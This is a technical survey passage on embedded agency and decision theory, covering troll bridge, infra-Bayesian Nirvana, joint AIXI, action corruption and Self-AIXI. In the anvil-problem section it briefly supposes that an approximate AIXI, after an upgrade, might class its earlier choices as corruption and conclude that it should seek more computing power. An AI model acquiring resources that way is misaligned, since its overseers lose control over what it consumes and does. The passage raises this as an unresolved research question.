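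*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the problem, without the troll. A program pays 10 for one action if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and always pays 5 for the other. Garrabrant had conjectured that proof lengths could show which consequences of an action are genuine. In the counterexample, an action has a provable consequence that intuitively would not really follow from it, and the post uses the details of the proof to argue that we should trust this intuition.

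Some people defend the agent's choice not to cross. If we know its code and see it step onto the bridge, we should expect an explosion, because only a failure of its logic would make it cross. An agent that acts only on proofs also has a good reason not to cross, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent.

The first defence describes what an observer should conclude, but the agent isn't an observer of its own choice. For example, a chess player might see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger and that bad players would bungle the checkmate, so she would bungle it if she made the sacrifice. She has judged the move by what it would imply about her skill, before working out its effect on the board. The second defence doesn't cover the probabilistic agent, which could have accepted a small risk.

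Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. Suppose S is provable and the agent crosses. It would not cross deliberately, so it must have crossed at random or under the chicken rule, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then gives S again. A logical inductor that explores might cross successfully for a long time, getting 10 every time, but it stops crossing once its market incorporates the proof.

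An ordinary reinforcement learner that never reasons about proofs can also fail here, because all its exploratory crossings end in an explosion. But if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Whether it fails depends on its prior, as with AIXI, while the agent that reasons logically becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, whatever it believed at first.

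Demski's troll, which inspects the agent's reasoning, is an unusual case, but it leaves the logical agent with two bad choices. Without a chicken rule the agent is open to spurious proofs, which arise in much simpler problems, and with one it can still prove nonsense about an action it would be right to take.

### A contradiction that pays infinitely well

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, does not assign one definite probability to the agent's own action. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that an agent's inability to fit into its own list of hypotheses is a special case of a general problem, that the true world may not be on the list.

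Each hypothesis in the theory is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, so it can be true of a world too complex for the agent to describe completely. The agent gives no probabilities to the members of a set. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the worst member and picks the policy with the highest score. If a hypothesis only puts the probability that the lever is live between 0.7 and 0.9, a pull is worth 0.7.

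The theory handles predictors with a device called Nirvana. We write down one environment for each choice that the predictor might foresee. If the agent makes a different choice, it contradicts that environment and receives an infinite reward. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it ignores the environments where it would receive that reward.

Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor:

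| | Take the opaque box only | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw one box, so the opaque box is full | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| Predictor foresaw both, so the opaque box is empty | infinite | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, taking one box would pay 1,000,000 or 0, depending on the prediction, and taking both would pay 1,001,000 or 1,000. The worst cases would be 0 for one box and 1,000 for both, so the agent would take both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, using Nirvana gives expected payoffs of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same as conditioning does.

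The value of each action comes from an environment in which the agent takes it, so no division by 0 occurs, however sure we are of the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that gives probability 0 to a wrong prediction reaches the same answer, so one might suspect that this method is just conditioning.

The two differ in a problem that *Functional Decision Theory* calls XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays because paying is proof that the house is fine, even though it has no effect on the termites.

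Suppose the rumour is true with probability 0.01. With the Nirvana device, each plan has a positive chance of contradicting the environment that predicted the other plan, so the agent ignores that environment when it evaluates the plan. Planning to pay then costs an average of $10,000 for termites and $990 for payments in response to letters, while planning to refuse costs only the $10,000, so the agent refuses. The theory's update rule also keeps the agent from changing its mind when the letter arrives.

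### Where the device needs help

Nirvana works only if the agent has a chance to prove the prediction wrong. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the second box is full before choosing, and the predictor fills it only if it foresees that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. Suppose the agent plans to do that, and to take both boxes if the second is empty. In the environment where the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one full, the second box is empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction, and it gets $1,000. A plan to take both boxes in either case has the same worst case, so an agent that compares plans by their worst case has no reason to choose the one that could earn it $1,000,000.

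In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, functional decision theory values leaving the $1,000 at about $990,000 and taking it at about $11,000.

Kosoy and Appel repair the device by letting a hypothesis give Nirvana an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The greedy prediction then has an infinitesimal chance of showing the agent a full box, and an infinite reward times that chance still counts as infinite. So the agent disregards that environment and gets $1,000,000. A finite reward in place of Nirvana would not be enough here, and it can also fail when the agent would expose the mistake only rarely or in the distant future. In the 2021 interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes, but for the transparent version this depends on allowing an infinitesimal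 chance of Nirvana.

Later work on the theory gave the infinite reward, which critics call artificial, a more natural origin. To evaluate an action, the agent discards every possibility that contradicts it and takes the worst case among the rest. If none remain, the worst case is the minimum of an empty set, which is infinite by mathematical convention.

This makes the device similar to the chicken rule. If the agent leaves the lever under every distribution in a hypothesis, pulling has infinite value, so the agent pulls. In a version of the theory where rewards lie between 0 and 1, a contradiction counts as 1, and even a merely improbable action looks attractive. For example, if the lever with the faulty arm is treated as a single distribution, a pull has a probability of about 0.0005. The value of pulling is then about 0.9995, nearly all of it credit for contradicting the distribution,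 while leaving the lever is worth 0.6002. The agent pulls because it expected not to, and it would pull even if the lever launched a missile.

The theory's answer is to add a second distribution, in which the agent pulls the lever on purpose and the lever is live with probability 1/2. Under that distribution a pull is worth 0.5, which is now the worst case, and leaving the lever is still worth about 0.6, so the agent leaves it alone, as AIXI would. The same change solves the cosmic ray problem. One distribution describes an agent that means to take the $1, and another describes an agent that means to take the $100. The rays are rare in both, so the agent takes the $100.

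But the second distribution describes what follows a deliberate pull, and the modeller had to supply it. If the modeller instead specified that every pull comes with a fault, the agent would believe that too, and it would be right in a world where pulls cause faults.

Such an error can persist however much experience the agent gains. The theory's main guarantee is that if the agent can learn which hypotheses on its list are true, and it is patient enough, it gets at least the reward that each true hypothesis allows it to secure. Suppose the only true hypothesis on the list is that leaving the lever alone gives a reward of 0.6. The agent can then satisfy the guarantee by leaving a live lever alone forever.

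## Predicting actions and percepts with one universal mixture (2025)

Exploration, the chicken rule and the Nirvana device are all additions to an agent that keep its untaken actions possible. Solomonoff's mixture needs no such addition because it already gives every finite string a positive probability. If the mixture predicts the agent's actions along with its percepts, the probability of a percept given an action is never 0/0, even if the agent always avoids that action.

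Using one universal mixture to predict both actions and percepts is the most direct way to put AIXI's actions inside its model. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, and in 2025 they used it to try to prove the failures that others had assumed.

### Joint AIXI and its weights

Joint AIXI treats a history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as a single string. Its list contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures νᵢ over such strings, and its mixture is M(h) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(h). To plan, it needs an action-conditional model, which it gets by multiplying the mixture's predictions for the successive percepts:

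M(e||a) = M(e₁ | a₁) · M(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · M(e₃ | a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃) · …

Joint AIXI then uses AIXI's own formula, with M(e||a) in place of ξ(e||a).

Each factor is a ratio of two mixtures, which we can rewrite as an average over the models:

M(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(hae) / M(ha) = Σ wᵢ(ha) · νᵢ(e | h, a)

with weights wᵢ(ha) = wᵢ · νᵢ(ha) / M(ha). The action a is part of the string ha, so it affects the weights before any percept arrives:

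wᵢ(ha) = wᵢ(h) · νᵢ(a | h) / M(a | h)

For AIXI, the last fraction would always be 1, but here it differs from model to model.

Joint AIXI therefore uses one set of weights to evaluate pulling the lever and another to evaluate leaving it alone. If its list contained only universe A (lever live, agent usually pulls) and universe B (lever dead, agent rarely pulls), it would expect 0.9 from a pull. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as the action-evidential rule, which they call arguably short-sighted because the agent doesn't also condition on the actions it plans to take later.

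Past actions keep their influence on the weights, so a model can do well by predicting the agent and badly by predicting the world. Take two models that give the following probabilities to what happens at each step:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Percept received, given the action | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Both (joint AIXI's weights) | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Percept only (AIXI's weights) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

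After ten steps, the joint mixture has shifted towards model 1 by a factor of about 6, while a mixture that counts only percepts has shifted towards model 2 by a factor of about 58.

This doesn't last if both models are computable, because the list then also contains a model that predicts actions as model 1 does and percepts as model 2 does. That model gives each step a probability of 0.81, so its weight eventually exceeds that of either model. More generally, if the agent follows a computable policy in a computable environment, the whole history comes from a process on the list, and the mixture's predictions converge.

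But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising over an uncomputable mixture, so its policy may not be on the list. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that joint AIXI may lack a grain of truth even in a computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about the actions and consider the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen them.

### A world that copies the action

The simplest test is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward equal to the action. Written as one string, the history might begin 11 00 00 11. Every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything.

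In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter asked whether Solomonoff's predictor can learn this kind of string, and remarked that every child would soon notice the repetition and predict the even bits perfectly. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply if the odd bits are incomputable, because then no process on the list produces the whole string.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) settled the question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They found that for some strings of this kind, M's probability for the copied bit doesn't converge to 1. They were interested in classification, where a program sees an image of a character and has to name it. A simple rule may connect images to names even if no simple or computable process generates the images.

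Wyeth and Hutter apply this to the copying environment. On the corresponding action sequence, M's probability for the correct reward is infinitely often at or below some fixed number less than 1, for example 0.9. M(e||a) is the product of these probabilities over all steps, and no factor exceeds 1, so the product goes to 0. After a hundred steps with probability at most 0.9, the product is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

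AIXI's mixture behaves differently. The copying environment is on its list with some weight w and gives the actual rewards probability 1, whatever the actions are. If a also stands for the string of rewards, which is the same as the string of actions, then

M(a||a) → 0, while ξ(a||a) ≥ w · 1 = w

Joint AIXI's model therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture, since no constant c > 0 can keep M(a||a) above c·ξ(a||a).

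### Where the probability goes

M fails because it predicts that the history will stop, not because it predicts the wrong reward. Lattimore and colleagues show this by constructing a string after which M gives almost no probability to either next bit. For a number n, they start with the empty string and approximate M from below. Whenever the string followed by one of the two possible next bits turns out to have a total probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they add the other bit to the string and continue.

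Each addition excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so the process ends after at most 2ⁿ additions. From then on, each continuation of the final string z has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. But z itself is much more probable, because a short program that knows only n can carry out the same process. It prints z and then runs forever without printing another bit. Its length is at most about 2·log₂ n bits plus a constant, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 20, the two continuations together have probability at most about 0.000002, while z has at least about 0.0025 times that constant.

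Joining such strings for larger and larger n then gives one infinite sequence on which M repeatedly assigns probability close to 1 to the sequence ending. Finally, each bit is written twice. A program that prints part of the original sequence and then gets stuck can be turned into a slightly longer one that gets stuck just before it would print a copied bit. The longer programs have a fixed fraction of the original weight, so a gap in the probability remains at the copied bits.

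Lattimore and colleagues add that the probability of the correct copy never falls below some positive constant. A predictor that only has to name the likelier bit would therefore still succeed eventually, but an agent that maximises expected reward could still choose wrongly. Suppose the lever is live, but after a pull the mixture gives reward 1 a probability of 0.5 and leaves the rest unassigned. If the missing probability counts as death, the pull is worth 0.5, so the agent takes 0.6 instead of pulling the lever. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, so this example only shows how a gap could matter.

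The failure also depends on how we define the probability of a history that ends in an action. Joint AIXI divides by M(ha), which includes the weight of programs that print the action and then get stuck. Meulemans and colleagues mention that one could instead divide by the sum of M(hae) over all percepts e. This excludes those programs and makes the percept probabilities sum to 1.

### Normalising the mixture

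Solomonoff himself preferred a version of his mixture that does this at every position:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

If M assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1 and 0.3 to it being 0, the normalised probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that normalising preserves dominance, so Solomonoff's theorem still holds. Most researchers have used the unnormalised version because it is technically convenient and the choice has seldom made a difference.

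Here it does. Let f be a computable function that reads a string and either predicts the next bit or declines to predict. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if all of f's predictions about an infinite sequence are correct, M_norm's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions where f predicts. The other bits can be arbitrary. The proof compares M with m, where m(x) is the probability that a random program prints exactly x and then halts:

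1. Consider the programs that print the history so far and then the wrong bit. We can use f to detect the mistake and stop each program there, so that it prints a definite finite string and halts.
2. M's probability for the history followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m's.
3. Adding a short instruction to flip the last bit turns a halting program for the wrong string into one for the right string x. So m gives both strings the same probability, up to a constant factor.
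4. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m(x)/M(x), which goes to 0 along every infinite sequence.

The last step is easy to see for a string of n zeros. One short program prints zeros forever, so M stays above a positive constant as n grows. A program that halts after n zeros must also encode n, so m goes to 0. For the general case, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky.

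Wyeth and Hutter use the theorem to show that a normalised joint mixture learns every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, provided the environment never stops. We can compute the next percept in such an environment by approximating the probabilities from below until one is positive. The environment can therefore serve as f, which predicts the percepts and makes no prediction for the actions. So the mixture's probability for the percept that follows goes to 1, whatever actions the adversary chooses.

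The theorem covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes. If the agent pulls the lever infinitely often, its predictions at those steps converge to the truth, but if it pulls only a few times, the theorem guarantees nothing about its predictions of what follows a pull.

The result also excludes random environments. If leaving the lever alone pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, neither reward is a mistake, so there is no point at which the proof can stop a program. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open and expected it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to it.

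### How quickly the normalised mixture learns

Lattimore and colleagues had also asked how fast the convergence is. They thought a constant times the complexity of f might bound the total error, where each error is the probability given to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that no such bound holds. They found no public proof of the unpublished result, so they used a different method, which also gives a new proof of convergence.

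Their method is a game between two players. Alice raises the probabilities of strings step by step, as an approximation of M from below would. Bob responds by raising the probabilities in a semimeasure of his own. He tries to give each history that obeys the pattern enough probability that Alice's probability for forbidden next bits is small in comparison. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, the semimeasure he builds is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it. M therefore also gives those histories enough probability to limit its errors.

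For a pattern that a program of k bits can check, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times k⁴ · 2²ᵏ. The errors must therefore go to 0, but the bound is large, since k⁴ · 2²ᵏ is about 2 · 10¹⁷ for k = 20. The bound falls to a constant times k³ · (log k)⁴ if the pattern is a classification rule, in which each predicted bit depends only on the latest input, and the rule runs within a fixed time limit. For k = 20, k³ · (log k)⁴ is about 3 · 10⁶. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a similar improvement is possible for all patterns.

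The sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, even in a world where every percept is 0. For some histories of N bits, the sum is at least a constant times log N / (log log N)². This expression grows extremely slowly, and with base-2 logarithms it is only about 10 when N is 2¹⁰²⁴.

AIXI's mixture ξ has a bounded total prediction error in the same world. Suppose ξ gives weight 1/1024 to the environment that always returns 0. Then, whatever the actions are, the probabilities that ξ gives to the successive percepts have a product of at least 1/1024. If ξ gives a percept probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is at most ln(1/p), so the errors add up to at most ln 1024, or about 6.9. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the sum is always bounded for mixtures of this kind, which take the other bits as inputs.

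So the normalised joint mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture either. If its errors add up to S, the product of its probabilities for the correct percepts is at most e⁻ˢ. On suitable histories this bound gets as close to 0 as we like, while AIXI's mixture never falls below 1/1024. Normalising makes the joint mixture's predictions converge in this world, but it doesn't give them AIXI's guarantee.

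These results concern deterministic patterns, so the random case remains open. Bauwens and Kuznetsov believe that the unnormalised failure shown earlier occurs for only some universal semimeasures, so the choice of mixture may matter for joint AIXI too.

### Averaging the environments instead

Joint AIXI first mixes the joint models and then extracts an environment from the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter suggest, in an aside, that the opposite order is arguably more natural. We first extract an environment νᵢ(e||a) from each joint model, by multiplying its predictions for the percepts, and then take the average:

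ζ(e||a) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(e||a)

After a history, the weight of model i is wᵢ · νᵢ(e||a) / ζ(e||a). The model's predictions about actions no longer affect its weight, so in the table above, ζ shifts towards model 2.

ζ dominates AIXI's mixture, and the proof is short. Combine ξ with any lower semicomputable policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is a lower semicomputable joint model, so it is on the list with some weight c. The environment we extract from it is ξ. Therefore ζ(e||a) ≥ c · ξ(e||a) for all actions and percepts. M is on the list too, so ζ also dominates joint AIXI's model. In the copying world, ζ gives the correct rewards at least a fixed positive probability on every action sequence, and its errors have a bounded sum.

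We can extract an environment from a model only if the model gives every action a positive probability. Many models on the list don't, but we can leave them out without affecting the proof, because both M and the combination of ξ with random actions give every history a positive probability.

Wyeth and Hutter observe that ζ seems to give weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but updates the weights by causal standards. Suppose the agent pulls a hundred separate levers, and half of them are live. In one model, pulling a lever is good evidence that it is live, and the extracted environment gives each pull a 0.9 chance of a reward. In another, the lever's state is independent of the agent, and the chance is 0.5. After the hundred pulls, the weight of the first model has fallen by a factor of about 10²² relative to the second. An agent that starts out treating its pulls as evidence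 that the levers are live can therefore learn from the rewards that they are not evidence.

The drawback is that ζ need not be lower semicomputable, because it is built from ratios of probabilities, even though every joint model on the list is. Wyeth and Hutter do not prove any results about an agent that plans with ζ.

They conjecture that AIXI's mixture ξ doesn't dominate joint AIXI's model either, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes help prediction. If ζ were lower semicomputable, it would be on AIXI's list, so ξ would dominate ζ and therefore joint AIXI's model. The conjecture thus implies that ζ isn't lower semicomputable. Any advantage in prediction can't come from a single computable joint model that gives every history a positive probability, because the environment extracted from that model is computable and so already on AIXI's list.

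### Would joint AIXI produce the bad sequence?

The non-convergence theorem relies on an adversary to choose the actions, but a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own. In the copying world, the best action is always 1. If joint AIXI always takes it from some point on, the whole history is computable, and M's predictions converge. The failing sequence is incomputable, so joint AIXI could produce it only by switching between 0 and 1 forever in a way that no program can reproduce. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would do this, or whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

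They would like to match what is known about AIXI by proving that joint AIXI's predictions converge quickly, on the histories it produces, in every environment on AIXI's list. They think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to define a separate mixture for environments. They also point out that reflective oracles resolve the problems described here.

Even quick convergence on those histories would not settle what the agent should expect from an action it does not take. Suppose joint AIXI has left the lever alone a thousand times. To evaluate a pull, it gives the most weight to models that predicted all thousand choices and still assigned a reasonable probability to a pull at the next step. If it has never seen a pull, those models may predict completely different rewards, and no percept has directly tested those predictions.

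## Agents that may not carry out their own plans (2023–2025)

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but it still plans with AIXI's formula, which takes a maximum at every later step. It therefore assumes that it will always choose the best action and carry it out. A physical agent can't count on either. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers studied agents that can learn that their own actions go wrong. Some of these agents can also doubt themselves without good reason and never discover the mistake.

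### Action corruption

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example from Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly.

An action corruption function f describes such faults:

f(a′ | h, a) = the probability that a′ happens if the agent chooses a after history h

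If the agent follows a policy π, the actions that happen follow a different policy, the corrupted one:

(f∘π)(a′ | h) = Σ f(a′ | h, a) · π(a | h)

with the sum over the actions a that the agent might choose.

Suppose a radioactive room contains a lever and a button. In each round, the agent can stay outside for a reward of 0.6, or enter and either pull the lever for 1 or press the button for 0. Whenever it chooses to pull the lever, there is a 1/2 probability that the radiation makes it press the button instead. Entering therefore has an expected reward of at most 0.5, so the agent should stay outside.

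AIXI's memory contains the actions that happened, and in it every pull gave 1 and every press gave 0. AIXI therefore plans to enter and pull, expecting 1. It gets 0.5 on average and enters again in the next round. On-policy convergence doesn't help, because the actions in memory don't come from AIXI's own policy.

The result depends on where the fault occurs. If the memory recorded "pull" and the arm then pressed the button, AIXI would learn that pulling works only half the time, just as it can learn that its left arm moves when it chooses to move its right arm. It can't learn about a fault that changes the action before the memory records it.

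### Two ways to continue from a corrupted history

We can define AIXI as the policy with the highest value under its mixture ξ, judged from the first step. This definition determines what AIXI does after every history it could produce itself, but not after a history that contains an action it would never have chosen. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether electrodes in AIXI's brain could teach it that its thinking is physical. They eventually realised they were assuming different behaviour after histories AIXI could not produce itself.

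One option is to accept the recorded actions and choose the best action from there, as in the formula given earlier. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller, where the friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game.

The other option is to recalculate. We fix a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI has one definite action after every history. The agent then uses its remembered percepts to work out what it would have done:

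a*₁ = AIXI's action at the start, a*₂ = AIXI's action after a*₁e₁, a*₃ = AIXI's action after a*₁e₁a*₂e₂, …

At each step, the agent recalculates the actions it would have chosen and acts as AIXI would after the history a*₁e₁a*₂e₂…, ignoring the actions that happened. It treats any difference between the chosen and actual actions as part of how the world responds to its choices. The recalculation multiplies the running time at step t by about t, but it doesn't make the agent any harder to approximate in the arithmetical hierarchy. Wyeth now calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

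In the radioactive room, the recalculated history contains only pulls, and about half of them gave 0. The agent learns that choosing to pull is worth 0.5, so it stays outside.

### The equivalence theorem

We can build the corruption into the environment. For an environment μ and a corruption f, let

μ_f(e||a) = Σ μ(e||a′) · f(a′₁ | a₁) · f(a′₂ | a′₁e₁, a₂) · …

with the sum over all strings a′ of actions that might happen. For the lever, μ_f gives reward 1 after a chosen pull with probability 1/2.

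Wyeth proved that AIXI with recalculated actions, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, has the same probability of receiving any given string of percepts as ordinary AIXI in μ_f, where nothing corrupts its actions.

1. Given the percepts so far, the recalculating agent is certain to choose a*, whatever actions happened before. The action a′ therefore happens with probability f(a′ | h, a*).
2. The probability that the actions a′ happen and the percepts e arrive is μ(e||a′) times the product of these factors.
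3. Adding this up over all a′ gives μ_f(e||a*), by definition. AIXI in μ_f also chooses a* when it receives e, so it receives e with the same probability.

The first step fails for an agent that accepts the recorded actions, because its next choice depends on which actions happened. The theorem still holds if any other deterministic policy replaces AIXI's.

The two agents therefore have the same value. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is also on AIXI's list, so AIXI's guarantees also apply to the recalculating agent. If the percepts also show the agent what its body did, as a mirror would, the theorem covers those actions too.

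### How far this answers the anvil problem

If engineers tamper with the computer without damaging it, an agent that accepts the recorded actions treats the results like the friend's mistakes and therefore learns nothing about anvils. The recalculating agent treats them as evidence for an environment μ_f in which f follows the physics of the agent's circuits. Such an f takes few extra bits to describe once μ describes the physics of everything else. In this environment, dropping an anvil on the computer corrupts every later action, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever. In the earlier example, the tampering would help raise q, the weight of such an environment, above 1/6.

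Wyeth therefore expects the recalculating agent to leave the anvil alone, at least after some supervised training. But the theorem only guarantees that the agent does as well as AIXI in μ_f, so its predictions about dropping an anvil it has never dropped still depend on its prior, as in Hutter's defence of AIXI. The recalculating agent's advantage is that it has relevant evidence to generalise from.

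Wyeth argues that this agent will come to believe its choices matter in the situations where they do, rather than conclude that they have no effect because physics already determines what its body does. As long as the computer works, the recalculated action predicts the body's behaviour perfectly. A physical simulation can't do as well, because AIXI isn't on its own list of hypotheses.

The theorem also assumes that f changes only the actions and leaves the memory of percepts and the recalculation intact. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, so after an upgrade it might classify its earlier, worse choices as corruption and conclude that it should seek more computing power. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen. Although the agent can learn that something interferes with its choices, it still has no hypothesis in which its computer produces them.

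### Self-AIXI: planning one step ahead

An agent that predicts its own behaviour doesn't need a separate account of corruption, because it can learn that it tends to press the wrong button. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first universal agent of this kind, Self-AIXI. It was intended as a theory for systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search through possible moves in a game and train a network to predict the results of the search, rather than as a way to handle corruption. While AIXI repeats its whole search after every percept, Self-AIXI learns what it usually does and uses that in place of the search.

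Self-AIXI has two mixtures. The mixture ξ over environments learns from percepts, as before. A second mixture β covers policies and learns from the agent's actions:

β(a | h) = Σ v(π | h) · π(a | h)

After each action a, the agent multiplies the weight v(π) by π(a | h) / β(a | h). It values each action by the reward it expects if it takes that action now and draws all its later actions from β, and then takes the action with the highest value. The formula maximizes only at the current step, whereas AIXI's maximizes at every step.

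In the two-step lever problem, AIXI expects 1.3 from pulling first and 1.2 from leaving first. If β gives probability p to the sensible choice at the second step, pulling first is worth 0.8 + 0.5p and leaving first is worth 1.1 + 0.1p, so Self-AIXI pulls first only if p is greater than 3/4. Self-AIXI would always make the sensible choice at the second step, since it has no later actions to predict, but at the first step it relies on β's prediction of that choice.

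### Does Self-AIXI become AIXI?

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI gradually improves itself. The value of its chosen action is at least the average value of its possible actions, weighted by the probabilities β gives them. The action then enters the history and β learns to predict it, so each new choice improves on a better prediction of the agent's behavior. If Self-AIXI's own policy is on β's list, β converges to it on the histories the agent produces, and the gain from each single-step improvement goes to 0.

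An agent that can't gain from changing one action might still gain from changing several. To rule this out, the proof looks at the shortfall, the difference between the best possible value after a history and the value of the agent's policy. It requires that even after the action with the largest expected shortfall, this shortfall is on average at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own actions, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the shortfall after an untaken action may be at most about 11% larger, and with γ = 0.99 about 1% larger. If the average gain from changing one action is below b, the average shortfall is then below

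b / (1 − γ(1 + α))

For b = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, that is about 0.18.

Catt and colleagues call this condition "sensible off-policy", and Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". If Self-AIXI meets it, the expected difference in value between AIXI and Self-AIXI goes to 0 in every environment on the list. Catt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets the condition except for some exotic lists of environments.

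They also had no example of a list that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues gave one using reflective oracles, which let a policy consult a mixture that includes that policy. They add that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of lists.

Catt and colleagues also ran experiments with approximations. Both programs used a random tree search, but one simulated its own future actions at random while the other predicted them from its past behaviour. After 10,000 steps, the average rewards were:

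| Game | Random future actions | Predicted future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three games and made no significant difference in the other two. There was only one run per game. Both programs searched several steps ahead, so the experiment did not test one-step planning. Both also took about 200 random actions in each run, mostly early on. These actions gave them data about choices they would otherwise have avoided, and the theory has no such source of data.

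### Self-reflective AIXI and the single mixture

In July 2025, Wyeth introduced self-reflective AIXI, which combines one-step planning with a single universal mixture over whole histories, completed by a reflective oracle. The agent conditions on the action it is considering and predicts everything that follows, including its own later actions. An oracle machine can compute its policy, so the history it produces in an oracle-computable environment comes from a process in its mixture. Its predictions on that history therefore converge, which is not guaranteed for joint AIXI.

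In the radioactive room, self-reflective AIXI learns that after entering it presses the button half the time. It expects 0.5 from entering, so it stays outside for 0.6, without any recalculation. It does worse than AIXI with recalculated actions if the radiation always swaps pressing and pulling. AIXI with recalculated actions learns to choose the button, so it ends up pulling and gets 1. Self-reflective AIXI knows that pulling gives 1, so it chooses to pull and ends up pressing the button. It learns to expect this and stays outside for 0.6. Wyeth finds its choice to pull fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should tell us which action we want when we are in control.

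He also gives a condition under which the agent values every action correctly in the limit. The corruption must always leave each action at least some fixed probability of happening. He admits that this condition implicitly introduces exploration.

With a reflective oracle, the single mixture and Self-AIXI's separate ones agree up to a constant factor. Let J be the joint mixture and ψ the mixture over environments.

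1. A machine can use β to produce actions and ψ to produce percepts. It is on J's list with some weight c, so J(h) ≥ c · β(a||e) · ψ(e||a).
2. J's predictions of percepts, given the history and the action, form an environment that an oracle machine can compute. This environment is on ψ's list with some weight c′.
3. J's predictions of actions likewise form a policy on β's list with some weight c″. Multiplying the two gives β(a||e) · ψ(e||a) ≥ c′ · c″ · J(h).

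Without the oracle, the second and third steps can fail, because J's conditional probabilities need not be lower semicomputable. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not embedded.

Both kinds of mixture converge to the truth on the histories the agent produces, so the constants matter less and less there. They can still matter a great deal for an action the agent does not take. If the three constants multiply to 2⁻²⁰, one mixture may assign probability 0.5 to a reward after that action while the other assigns it less than one in a million.

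### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits a researcher who posts as Diffractor with an example of how the off-policy condition can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. Suppose staying is worth 0.5. If the agent jumps into the water, it can either swim across, which is worth 1, or sink and drown, which is worth 0. It is an excellent swimmer and knows all of this.

AIXI jumps, because its formula assumes that it will swim once it is in the water. An agent that plans one step ahead gives itself some probability s of swimming, so jumping is worth

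s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0 = s

and it jumps only if s is greater than 1/2. With s = 0.4 it stays. If it ever were in the water, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim, so its estimate of itself is wrong. But it never gets into the water, so it never tests the estimate. The policies "stay, but swim if in the water" and "stay, but sink if in the water" both predict that it stays, so a thousand days on the island leave their relative weights unchanged.

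The off-policy condition rules out this problem by assumption. After staying, the agent has nothing left to decide, so its shortfall is 0. After jumping, its predicted shortfall is 1 − s. No multiple of 0 is as large as 1 − s unless s = 1, so the condition holds only if the agent is already sure that it would swim.

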